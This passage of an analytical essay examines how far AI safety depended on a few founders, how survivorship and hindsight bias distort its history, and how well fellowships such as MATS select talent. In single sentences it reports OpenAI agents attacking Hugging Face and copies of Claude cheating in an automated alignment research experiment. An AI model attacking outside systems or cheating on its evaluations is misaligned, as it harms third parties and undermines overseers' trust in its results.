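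The centre's work didn't stall after Christiano left, which is some evidence against Soares's view. But its researchers were still following the direction Christiano had set, and nobody knows how much faster they would have progressed if he had stayed. A better test will come if they eventually have to abandon that direction and find a new one without him.

### Karnofsky and Bostrom

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy gradually. He took leave in 2023 to work directly on AI risk, giving up his post as co-chief executive to Alexander Berger, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Open Philanthropy's AI grants grew that year, which suggests that it could manage without him by then. But this is little evidence about how much it needed him in 2015, when he was deciding whether to fund AI safety at all. Moskovitz and Tuna also stayed, and losing them would have been a much harder test of whether Open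 Philanthropy depended on a few people.

Bostrom, by contrast, left Oxford after his institute closed. By the institute's own account, the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, and Bostrom resigned. It might well have survived his departure if the faculty had wanted it to.

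After the Future of Humanity Institute closed, its researchers found other places to work. Ord stayed at Oxford in another group, Anders Sandberg moved to an institute in Stockholm, and Bostrom kept writing. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had started inside the institute, had already become independent in 2021. But the field lost a place where philosophers could spend years on questions that most departments thought strange, and few such places exist. The closure also shows that fame is a poor guide to power, since Bostrom had readers all over the world but could not get his own faculty's permission to hire.

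### Five days without Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had full legal authority to do this, and Altman had no shares he could use to outvote it, so in Jones and Olken's terms he looked more like a democratic leader than an autocrat.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered him a job and said it would hire them too. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computers. Five days after the dismissal, and after appointing two interim chief executives, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted to remove him, said he regretted it and lost his board seat. Fortune noted that people with backgrounds in technology and business replaced most of the board members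 who had removed Altman.

OpenAI depended on Altman in an unusual way: he was hard to replace because the staff and investors refused to accept a replacement, and nobody had time to find out whether the company would do worse work under someone else. Many of the staff admired him, but they were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. For example, an employee's shares might be worth $2 million if the company held together and $200,000 if most of her colleagues left. Once most of them had signed a threat to follow Altman, she would have a strong reason to want him back, even if she thought the new chief executive would be just as good.

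So Altman's return is strong evidence of his power but only weak evidence of his ability. It also affected safety. If Kahn's sources are right, the Superalignment team lost its protector because of the failed dismissal, and the board's most important means of control looked much less credible afterwards.

### More departures in 2026

Later departures from OpenAI had less dramatic effects. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had replaced Lilian Weng as head of safety systems, left in July 2026 after two years in the job. Saachi Jain became interim head of the safety teams. They now report to Mia Glaese, whose new post covers both research and safety. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a head of research.

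The job therefore continued after its holder left, though perhaps with less independence. OpenAI later said that its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, starting the day after the news of Heidecke's departure. It would be a mistake to blame the attack on the departure, because a change of management is very unlikely to have altered the models' behaviour or the security of their tests overnight.

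OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". Achiam left OpenAI later in 2026, so his departure cannot have caused the team's end. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists him and Heidecke among ten senior people who left that year, but the list also includes the heads of revenue and marketing, so some of the safety departures were probably part of ordinary turnover. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) notes that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic, where they may still be useful to the field.

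Leaving can even increase someone's influence. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. When Vox reported that departing employees who refused could lose their shares, Altman said he was embarrassed and promised to change the terms. Kokotajlo then led the writing of *AI 2027*, which he would have found very difficult to publish as an employee.

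Public resignations may have less effect as they become more common. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on its major models, resigned in October 2026 and criticised the company's culture in *The Atlantic*. He admitted that such announcements had become "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Outsiders can at least check the results of Robinson's departure by comparing OpenAI's later safety reports with the earlier ones.

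## How hindsight and survivorship distort the record

Daniel Kokotajlo became better known after he left OpenAI, but histories of the field leave out people who resigned and were never heard from again. Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from those who made it through a selection process. It affects nearly everything written about AI safety's founders, because the writers already know who succeeded.

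### People who leave no story

One researcher who joined the people worrying about AI in 2009 remembers about twenty of them living near San Francisco and many more commenting on blogs, but histories usually mention only a handful. The 2020 survey of influences also left people out, since it mostly reached those who had stayed involved.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 equally able people set out to warn the world about AI, and each has a 2% chance of great influence. About four will have it, and the chance that at least one will is

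1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

All 200 people were clever, stubborn and early, so these qualities can't explain why four of them succeeded. A biographer who studies only those four will find the qualities in each of them but won't see that the other 196 had them too.

Ability explains the difference only if it was rarer among the other 196. If 20 of them were as able as the four, then 4 of the 24 able people succeeded (17%) and none of the other 176 did. Ability would then matter a great deal, though five out of six able people would still fail. The four biographies would be the same whether ability was rare or common among the other 196.

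Coincidences can also look like causes in such a small group. If half of the 200 people loved science fiction as children, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four successful ones did. A biographer who considers 30 independent traits, each shared by half of the 200, should expect the four to have about two of them in common by luck.

### Outcomes that look obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four possible outcomes and asked how probable each was. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group.

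In one version, students who had not been told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Across six versions, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 cases, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who had not been told.

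The outcome the students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those told of a British victory thought it important that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, and those told of a Gurkha victory thought it much less important. Biographers can easily judge facts by outcomes in the same way. That Yudkowsky discovered Vinge at 11 seems significant because of what he did later, but plenty of other children read Vinge.

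The effect in these experiments was moderate. Hearing of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, which would turn a 2% chance into about 4% (though the least likely outcome that Fischhoff tested started at 6%). An effect of that size is not enough to make an obscure essayist look destined to found a field. Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias and reports evidence of it from around the world.

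Written histories may show less hindsight bias than individual memories do. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) cites research that found the bias in Wikipedia's articles on disasters but not in those on elections or other events. If this applies to AI, hindsight bias is more likely in accounts of the attack on Hugging Face than in accounts of how MIRI began.

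Hindsight can lead people to underrate famous individuals as well as overrate them. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", a growing sense that whatever happened had to happen. Someone who knows that AI safety became a field may conclude that Yudkowsky was bound to found it, or that somebody was bound to. The second conclusion supports the view that he was replaceable. Estimates of how soon people would have worried about AI without the early advocates of AI safety are open to the same error, because everyone who makes them knows about ChatGPT.

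### Attention attracts attention

Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, also noticed that famous scientists get most of the credit for work they share with unknown ones. He called this the Matthew effect, after the gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. It is an example of cumulative advantage, in which an early lead brings further gains.

When readers favor writers who are already popular, chance can give one of two equally good writers a much larger audience. In a simple model, both writers start with one reader, and each new reader chooses between them with a probability equal to each writer's share of the readers so far. After thousands of readers, every possible split is about equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one writer has more than four-fifths of the audience.

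History happens only once, so nobody can check whether the other writer might have won. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), avoided this problem by running several histories in parallel. They set up a website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and participants saw only their own world's counts.

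The same songs reached different ranks in different worlds, and downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. In a second experiment, Salganik and colleagues listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. Success became even more unequal and harder to predict.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently, and found that quality limited a song's success but didn't determine it. The best songs almost never flopped and the worst almost never became hits, but almost any other outcome was possible. Anyone who saw only one world would have found its hits easy to explain, because its listeners seemed to agree about what was good.

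Good work can also recover from a poor start. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed some of their 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the real ranking of songs. Most songs' false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually regained their audience. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests one way this could happen. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, their choices give those who come later a reason to do the same.

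Readers of AI safety writing often find it through links, forum votes and friends, much as listeners in the experiments' eight worlds followed download counts. But these readers may spend years on an argument, so they have more chances to correct a bad early ranking than teenagers choosing a song. The experiments suggest that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had to be good to become so famous, but that other good writers might have become as famous if they had attracted the first readers.

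### Credit and blame

Participants and fundraisers have reasons to exaggerate their influence. An organisation that wants donations will describe what would not have happened without it, as Coefficient's chief executive did when he wrote that its early grants had jump-started the field. People who were there at the beginning would also like to believe that what they took part in was important.

Critics have their own reasons to hold a few people responsible, since it is easier to blame Yudkowsky for the AI race than to blame cheap computer chips. Samuel Butler was warning about machines in 1863, yet some people even believe that AI executives invented the idea of extinction risk to advertise their products.

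Admirers and critics both gain from saying that someone was enormously important, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Claims that embarrass the speaker, like Yudkowsky's account of introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel, deserve more trust, although this one still portrays him as important.

### The opposite mistake

The people a biased history credits may still have been important. In the example of the 200 people, the four who succeeded did so by luck, but they did have great influence. If four people with different beliefs had succeeded instead, the field might have turned out very differently.

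Survivorship can also hide important people. Programmers spent years correcting dates in software before 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Similarly, if somebody talked an AI company out of a dangerous experiment in 2019, historians have no accident to write about and may never learn that person's name.

Other people lose credit because their ideas become so familiar that nobody remembers or cites the source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation." People in AI safety who wrote less down, such as Amodei and Shulman compared with Christiano, are at a similar disadvantage. A historian who only gave famous people less credit would still overlook these people.

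### Was Yudkowsky recognisable early?

A historian can guard against these errors by reading documents written at the time, listing comparable people who failed, checking what informed observers predicted, and counting harmful influence as well as good. These methods could usefully test the claim that Yudkowsky was recognisable early as the person who would found AI safety.

Documents from 2001 support part of this account. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described that year how to design an AI that would remain benevolent, so he had already chosen his subject. In May, Ray Kurzweil's website published *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory. Yudkowsky had also shown unusual ability as a child. In *The ways of child prodigies* (2005), he recalls scoring 1410 at age 11 on the SAT, a university entrance test that Americans normally take at about 17.

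But in *Making HAL Your Pal*, a profile of Yudkowsky for *Wired*, McCullagh (2001) gave the score without the age and said it was not far below the average at Stanford or MIT. The score that now suggests a prodigy therefore looked to *Wired*'s readers like that of an ordinary good student.

The experts McCullagh consulted were unimpressed. One well-known researcher called the treatise on friendly AI "Worthless speculation" and wanted to see working code. Alon Halevy, an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, thought making an AI friendly would be easy compared with making it intelligent. McCullagh described Vinge, not Yudkowsky, as the closest thing the movement had to a leader.

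People who knew Yudkowsky's work better had doubts too. Eugene Leitl forwarded the article to a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, but he did not believe the project was real. In a reply to the article, Adrian Tymes (2001) wrote that it "has promise", but he had offered many months earlier to help build part of the system and was still waiting for the notes he needed. Yudkowsky answered the same day that work on his planned programming language could not start until someone was available to run it full-time. Tymes saw at most a single-digit percentage chance that Yudkowsky's handling of the new publicity would decide whether a friendly AI arrived in time.

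Recognition was still patchy seven years later. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan admits that when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

This is a small sample, and admirers may have had less reason to write to the list. Brian and Sabine Atkins had been impressed enough to start an institute with him. The sceptics were also mostly judging whether he could build an AI. They were right to doubt that, but he became influential by writing essays and attracting people. Someone could therefore have judged the software correctly and still not foreseen his influence.

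There were other candidates in 2001.

- Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, had published *March of the Machines*, a book predicting that machines would come to dominate humans, in 1997.
- Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was arguing that designers should make superintelligent machines care about human happiness.
- Eric Drexler had written a famous book on nanotechnology and co-founded the Foresight Institute, whose safety guidelines were Yudkowsky's model for his own. No comparable field of nanotechnology safety grew out of them.
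- Ben Goertzel ran Webmind, a company that was trying to build a thinking machine and was about to fail. Shane Legg had worked there.

Warwick had a university post and Drexler had an institute that was already about fifteen years old, but Yudkowsky had neither. His test score didn't single him out either, because talent searches based at Johns Hopkins University had identified thousands of extremely able children by the mid-1990s. In an autobiographical essay that McCullagh quotes, Yudkowsky says he can save the world because he is "the only one who can make the effort". People who fail can be just as confident, but hardly anyone quotes them later, so his claim may look more prescient now than it was.

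A careful observer in 2001 might have put Yudkowsky among the ten people most likely to start a field like AI safety, but would have needed luck to pick him out from the other nine.

It would have been even harder to predict whether Yudkowsky's influence would be good. McCullagh called him an activist trying to speed the arrival of the Singularity, the point at which technological progress becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. He also quoted Yudkowsky's essay, which said, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." Yudkowsky later changed his mind, but anyone who funded his institute when it opened was funding an attempt to build superhuman AI sooner.

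## Whether influential people can be found in advance, and what that means for funding

A donor in 2001 who had narrowed the candidates to ten could have supported all of them for five years at $50,000 a year each. That would have cost $2.5 million, under 0.5% of what donors gave to AI safety in 2025. Some of the money would have paid for attempts to build AI sooner, and much of the rest would have achieved little. But a donor can fund a founder without knowing which candidate it will be, as long as the list is short enough to fund everyone on it and the support changes what they do.

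### Searches for gifted teenagers

The most selective programmes look for people when they are very young. SPARC, which began in 2012, is a free summer camp in the United States for mathematically gifted secondary-school students, and ESPR is its European counterpart. MIRI's summer programme took older people and taught them about its research problems. None of the three seems to have published data comparing its students with similar applicants it rejected, so nobody can say how many of their successful alumni would have succeeded anyway.

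The Atlas Fellowship spent much more. By July 2022 it had $5 million from Open Philanthropy and $5 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, and it offered students scholarships of up to $50,000. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, an entry in a database of non-profits, reports that the fellowship taught 106 students in 2022, in five programmes of 11 days each. The $10 million comes to about $94,000 for each of those students, although some of the money was presumably for later years.

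When the Atlas Fellowship closed in November 2023, its director wrote in *November 2023 Update* (2023) that he had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year but that funders were no longer likely to pay for it. He admitted that the programme had helped talented young people start ambitious projects "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". Organisers rarely say this about their own work, so it deserves some weight. But he wrote this about a year and a half after the first programmes, when most of the students were still at school or university.

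Searches like these take a long time to judge. Someone who was 17 at the first SPARC camp is about 31 now. Two people who interned at MIRI in 2013 now work for MATS, a research fellowship, according to its staff biographies. Both had gone on from MIRI to work for a cybersecurity training company, and one returned to AI safety only in 2026, through a BlueDot course. Someone evaluating the internships in 2020 would have counted both as failures, and someone evaluating them in 2026 would have to divide the credit for the person who returned that year between MIRI and BlueDot.

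### Courses, camps and student groups

Broad programmes cost much less per person, but a smaller share of their participants go on to work in AI safety. At AI Safety Camp, teams of beginners spend a few weeks on a research project under a mentor. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers as a result of the camp. The assessors looked up the careers of 101 participants, identified those who did more safety research after the camp than before, and judged whether each would have done so without it.

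That is a more serious attempt to estimate counterfactual impact than most programmes make, but it doesn't replace a comparison group. It rests on the assessors' judgement of between five and ten people (5–10% of 101). The camp's organisers commissioned the work, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp.

In a fundraising appeal, the camp's organisers quoted a preliminary result of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. They put the cost per participant at $600 to $3,000. Dividing that by a success rate of 5–10% gives $6,000 to $60,000, so the published range is narrower than the evidence justifies. Even $60,000 would be cheap for a new researcher. The organisers also warned that they were running out of money and might have to give up, although the current edition had 130 participants.

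BlueDot's courses are even broader. At least six MATS staff took them on their way into the field. This shows that the courses reach useful people, but not how many of those people needed the courses to get there. None of the 17 programmes examined in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* had followed up the applicants it narrowly rejected.

A student group at Yale used to interview and score applicants for its introductory fellowship, and had advised other groups to be selective too. The organisers noticed that a few people who had barely got in became some of the most engaged members. In *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*, McCurdy and Woodside compared the scores with later engagement and found no correlation. They tentatively advised groups with enough room to stop being selective.

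Commenters objected that the analysis covered only people whom the group had admitted, which can hide how well scores predict success among all applicants. Height, for example, barely predicts success among professional basketball players, because short players reach that level only if they are exceptionally skilful, but a coach choosing among schoolchildren should still consider it. The objection is strongest for the terms in which Yale interviewed 37 or 40 people for about 15 places. In its spring terms, the group admitted most of the people it interviewed, so any effect of the scores would have been easier to detect. A group at the London School of Economics repeated the exercise and found that applicants' total scores predicted the quality of discussion but not engagement. Some of the component scores did predict engagement, but testing several scores in a small group makes a chance pattern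 more likely.

### MATS

MATS is more selective than the courses but takes adults who can start work soon. It accepts about 4–7% of applicants and pairs them with experienced researchers for about three months. Its summer 2026 programme offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing time, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. About three-quarters of fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months.

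By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows. It reported that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. MATS clarified in a later announcement that these percentages cover only people who finished before 2025. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo and is now a MATS mentor, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is in a good position to know, but his statement appears in an advertisement.

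A separate dataset covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. Its compiler also found that about 80% were still working in AI safety, but described the figure as a quick estimate. The dataset includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. If none of the missing alumni worked in the field, the true figure would be only 27–40%. It is probably much closer to 80%, but people who leave a field have less reason to mention a fellowship in it.

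Programmes can also count the same success twice. About 21.5% of the 647 people in the dataset had done at least one other fellowship. When someone goes from one programme to another and then gets a job, both programmes can list them as a success, just as an author and a funder can each claim full credit for a joint result.

In 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni and received 123 replies. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people chose better research or technical skills, the most common answer, while 30 chose a stronger CV, 24 chose professional connections and 21 chose a reference from a mentor. These benefits may differ in counterfactual impact, because a new skill adds to what the field can do, whereas a good reference may only decide which of two capable people gets a job. The alumni who replied were probably more successful than those who didn't.

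One of the camp's organisers guessed that MATS costs about $50,000 per person. If 80% of fellows end up in the field and half of those would have got there anyway, MATS adds two researchers for every five fellows, at $125,000 each. That is 4 to 10 times the camp's own estimate of its cost per added researcher, so to match the camp per dollar, the average researcher MATS adds would have to be worth 4 to 10 times as much. This rough calculation leaves out the improvement in fellows who would have joined anyway, which could easily be the larger benefit.

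### What applications predict

The best evidence on whether AI safety programmes can pick the right people is *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), which covers applications to five cohorts. The document names no author or publisher, but it uses MATS's internal records, refers to "our" scoring system and mentions work by the staff member who runs the application process, so it was almost certainly written inside MATS. It is quite critical of MATS's methods, which makes it more believable.

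About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and helped score the rest. About 600 reached the final stage, where research teams ranked them, and about 120 received offers. Mentors had not yet rated these fellows, so the analysis used three earlier cohorts to test whether applications predicted how well fellows did.

*C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared mentors' ratings with coding scores, education, experience and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores. Its text says that these features explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but two of its three figures are higher. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming that it used five features for the seventh cohort and nine for the others.

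| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected from meaningless features | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 9% | about 0% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The correction is needed because a formula with many features can fit a small group partly by luck. Even if k features are unrelated to the ratings of n fellows, they will appear to explain k/(n − 1) of the variation on average. The result for the seventh cohort is no better than this chance level. The corrected figures are all under 25%, so the text is roughly right, though it doesn't give this reason.

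Another section, *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, found that four scores from reviewers explained 16% and 18% of the variation in the last two cohorts, or about 12% in each after the same correction. A language model's simple counts of each applicant's skills explained only 5% and 6%, close to what chance would produce. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair to its newer system, which uses much more than these counts.

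The basketball problem pushes the other way, because MATS can compare only the people it admitted. Let r be the correlation between a signal and performance among all applicants, and let u be the spread of the signal among those admitted, as a fraction of its spread among all applicants. The correlation among the admitted is then

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If a programme admits only the top 5% of applicants by the signal, u is about 0.37. A correlation of 0.5 among all applicants then shrinks to 0.21 among those admitted, and the share of variation explained falls from 25% to about 4%. MATS does not admit people by a single score, so the correlation probably shrinks less there. Still, applications may predict performance across the whole pool considerably better than the table suggests.

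This also casts doubt on one of the analysis's firmest recommendations, to drop or play down a standard coding test. According to *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. Yet among fellows, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts. This pattern could appear even if coding ability mattered a lot, because someone who got in with a poor coding score must usually have been impressive in other ways. MATS instead concludes that the test selects for something that doesn't matter. In two of the cohorts, better coders tended to get lower marks for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29 and −0.33), as one would expect if MATS had accepted weaker coders because they were committed.

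*A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between MATS's overall score and results on a five-hour engineering exercise that Anthropic and OpenAI gave some finalists. The 87 people tested had all passed several rounds already, and the true correlation among them could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26.

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of success. Mentors rate fellows on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation in their ratings. *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that formulas based on applications ranked a fellow who later published above one who didn't about three-quarters of the time. The smallest of these samples had only 21 people, and nobody tested the formulas on fellows whose data hadn't been used to create them.

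In medicine, which has a longer record, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied national data on more than 4,600 graduates of American programmes that train doctors to be researchers. Marks, admission test scores and the other application data did not predict who would have a research career after training. This study also covers only people who were admitted. Past citations and Olympiad results predict later achievement better, perhaps because they measure work similar to what people do later.

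Even good predictions of mentors' ratings would help little in predicting who will be influential decades later. Suppose application scores correlate 0.5 with mentors' ratings, and those ratings correlate 0.4 with the logarithm of later influence. If the scores contain no other information about influence, they correlate 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with that logarithm.

### How selective to be

A simple model shows when selection is worth paying for. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

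Assume that the value of applicants' future work follows a log-normal distribution, where s is again the standard deviation of its logarithm. A signal, such as an application score, has a correlation of r with that logarithm, and a programme admits the top fraction p of applicants by the signal. With perfect foresight, their share of all the value would be Φ(s − z), as before, where z is the cut-off for the top p on a standard bell curve. With an imperfect signal it is Φ(rs − z). Dividing by p gives the average value of the people admitted, as a multiple of the average applicant's:

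Φ(rs − z) / p

I think 1.5 is a reasonable value for s. Someone from MATS wrote after its summer 2023 programme that one to five scholars might plausibly account for most of the impact. In a cohort of about 60, that implies an s between 1.4 and 2.1. If s is 1.5 and p is 5%, the average person admitted is worth 3.7 times as much as the average applicant when r is 0.5, and 1.8 times as much when r is 0.2.

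Selection can therefore pick a much better group than chance would. But even with the stronger signal, the 5% of people the programme accepts account for only 19% of the total value. With perfect foresight, the accepted 5% would still account for only 44%. A donor who uses a talent search should expect most future influential people to come from elsewhere.

Whether a funder should be selective depends on what the support costs. For example, a funder might have 2,000 applicants and two possible programmes. A fellowship would cost $60,000 a person and lead the average applicant to do extra work worth $20,000. A course would cost $500 a person and lead the average applicant to do extra work worth $1,500. Both would help people in proportion to the value of their work. The table gives the total benefit minus the cost.

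| | Admit everyone | Admit the top 5%, r = 0.5 | Admit the top 5%, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | −$80m | +$1.4m | −$2.4m |
| Course | +$2.0m | +$0.5m | +$0.2m |

The fellowship is worth running only if it is selective and has a good signal for choosing applicants. The course does best when it takes everyone, even with better selection, because turning away 95% of applicants saves very little money.

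The same model gives the ideal cut-off. Someone whose signal is exactly z has an expected value of e^(rsz − r²s²/2) times the average, so a programme should admit everyone for whom this multiple exceeds the cost of a place divided by the average benefit. If r is 0.5, the fellowship should take about 3% of applicants and the course about 86%. If r is 0.2, the fellowship should take almost nobody and the course almost everyone.

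The model probably overstates the value of talent searches in two ways. First, the best people in the model gain most from support, but they may be the ones who would have done well without it. A brilliant mathematician with offers from several laboratories, for example, doesn't need a stipend. Second, the model counts all influence as good. If a fifth of the value of the fellows' extra work were harm instead, the net benefit would be three-fifths as large. With the strong signal, the average benefit would drop from $74,000 a person to about $44,000, which is less than the fellowship costs.

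### Learning more before paying more

A donor can fund both the course and the fellowships, and part of the course's value may be that it helps identify who should get a fellowship. Suppose applications have a correlation of only 0.2 with later value, but watching people work on the course raises the correlation to 0.5. Giving everyone the course and then offering fellowships to the best 5% gains $2.0 million from the course and $1.4 million from the fellowships. Choosing the same number of fellows from their applications alone loses $2.4 million.

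Employers seem to think watching people work is the best test. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the people the field needed. The interviewees trusted their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague they respected, more than CVs, interviews or even publications. Some complained that three-month projects were too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people.

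To compare these proposals in the model, suppose a long trial gives a correlation of 0.5 and an employer hires the best 5%. If short trials let the employer try out five times as many people for the same number of jobs, it can hire the best 1%, and the short trials do better as long as their correlation is above about 0.36. Four weeks might well be enough for that in engineering, where people finish things quickly, but perhaps not in the slow conceptual research that Soares considers most important.

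Relying on recommendations also has a drawback. The MATS analysis found that, among references, those from people at AI safety organisations best predicted whom research teams would choose. But they predicted mentors' ratings only modestly, and added little to predictions based on other information. Referees may have noticed qualities that the ratings miss, or the teams may have favoured people their friends knew.

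A programme could also find out much more about its own effects at little expense. MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list in 2026. It could follow up those who never got a place and compare them with the fellows who only just did. With n people in each group, and about half of them working in AI safety two years later, the smallest difference such a comparison would reliably detect is roughly

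2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

which is 26 percentage points for 60 people and 13 points for four cohorts of that size. If MATS doubles people's chances of entering the field, one or two cohorts would show it. Choosing at random among borderline applicants would make the comparison fairer. Since reviewers can barely tell these applicants apart, a lottery would cost almost nothing in quality.

### Whether the past is still a guide

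Early donors could hardly have run a fellowship with 2,000 applicants, because the field had only a few dozen people. They had to fund whoever turned up, and some of those people had no rivals for years. The field now has more than 1,000 full-time workers, so the next talented researcher is much more likely to duplicate somebody else's work. The record of the 2000s therefore supports searching in neglected areas, where one person can still be the first, more than it supports searching harder for the next alignment researcher.

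The shortages have also changed. The people MATS interviewed said that many promising juniors wanted to join but that there were too few senior researchers to supervise them. As a result, organisations hired only people who needed little help. Suppose a field has 20 supervisors who can each take three juniors, and 100 juniors want places. Then 40 juniors will go without, and finding ten more juniors would raise that number to 50. Adding five supervisors would create 15 places.

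This shortage may be less severe than it sounds. For MATS's winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 scholars, but MATS expected to accept only 80. So plenty of researchers were willing to supervise someone for a few months while MATS paid the costs. Organisations may be shorter of managers for permanent junior hires, which are a bigger commitment. MATS also had a financial interest in the interviews' findings, since it used them to ask for donations.

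Managers and advocates may be scarcer than researchers. One critic of the present system counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, but only three were for people who didn't want to do research. Each of those three accepted no more than 2% of applicants. He argued that someone who just misses the standard for a research fellowship might be among the best 1% at advocacy or government work, but that the system makes people think research is the only way in. He relied on a survey of movement leaders, in which the most sought-after skills were leadership, policy expertise and dealing with the media.

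An experienced recruiter disagreed about managers. He said he had taught researchers to manage people adequately, but could not teach a professional manager enough about the research to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed. This is a reasonable defence of using research fellowships to find research managers, but it doesn't apply to people who would talk to voters or legislators, and a coding test is unlikely to find such people. MATS has since opened tracks for policy and for people who want to found organisations.

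Automation may change the value of talent more than any of this. MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They reported that senior engineers use AI tools much better than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who can devise new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. These predictions come from 23 people, and MATS had not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had been.

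Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers fits them fairly well. The copies of Claude beat the human researchers, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and some of the copies cheated. If that pattern holds, a programme that trains people to run well-defined experiments may be preparing them for work that machines will soon do more cheaply, while the people who choose problems and catch cheating will have far more research to direct.

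Even if machines multiply the effect of good judgement, donors might not gain more by concentrating on finding a few exceptional people. In the model, the benefit of selection depends on r multiplied by s. If automation raised s from 1.5 to 2, but r fell from 0.5 to 0.3 because judgement is harder to test than coding, the top 5% would be worth 3.0 times the average applicant, down from 3.7, even though individual contributions had become more unequal.

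Shorter timelines also weaken the case for finding people young. A gifted 16-year-old who attends a camp in 2027 will probably not finish a first degree until about 2033, by which time the interviewees expect junior technical work to have shrunk. Some of Atlas's staff seem to have reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when they decided they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves. A donor worried about the next few years would get more from helping experienced managers, officials and engineers change careers, and would have far more past work to judge them by.
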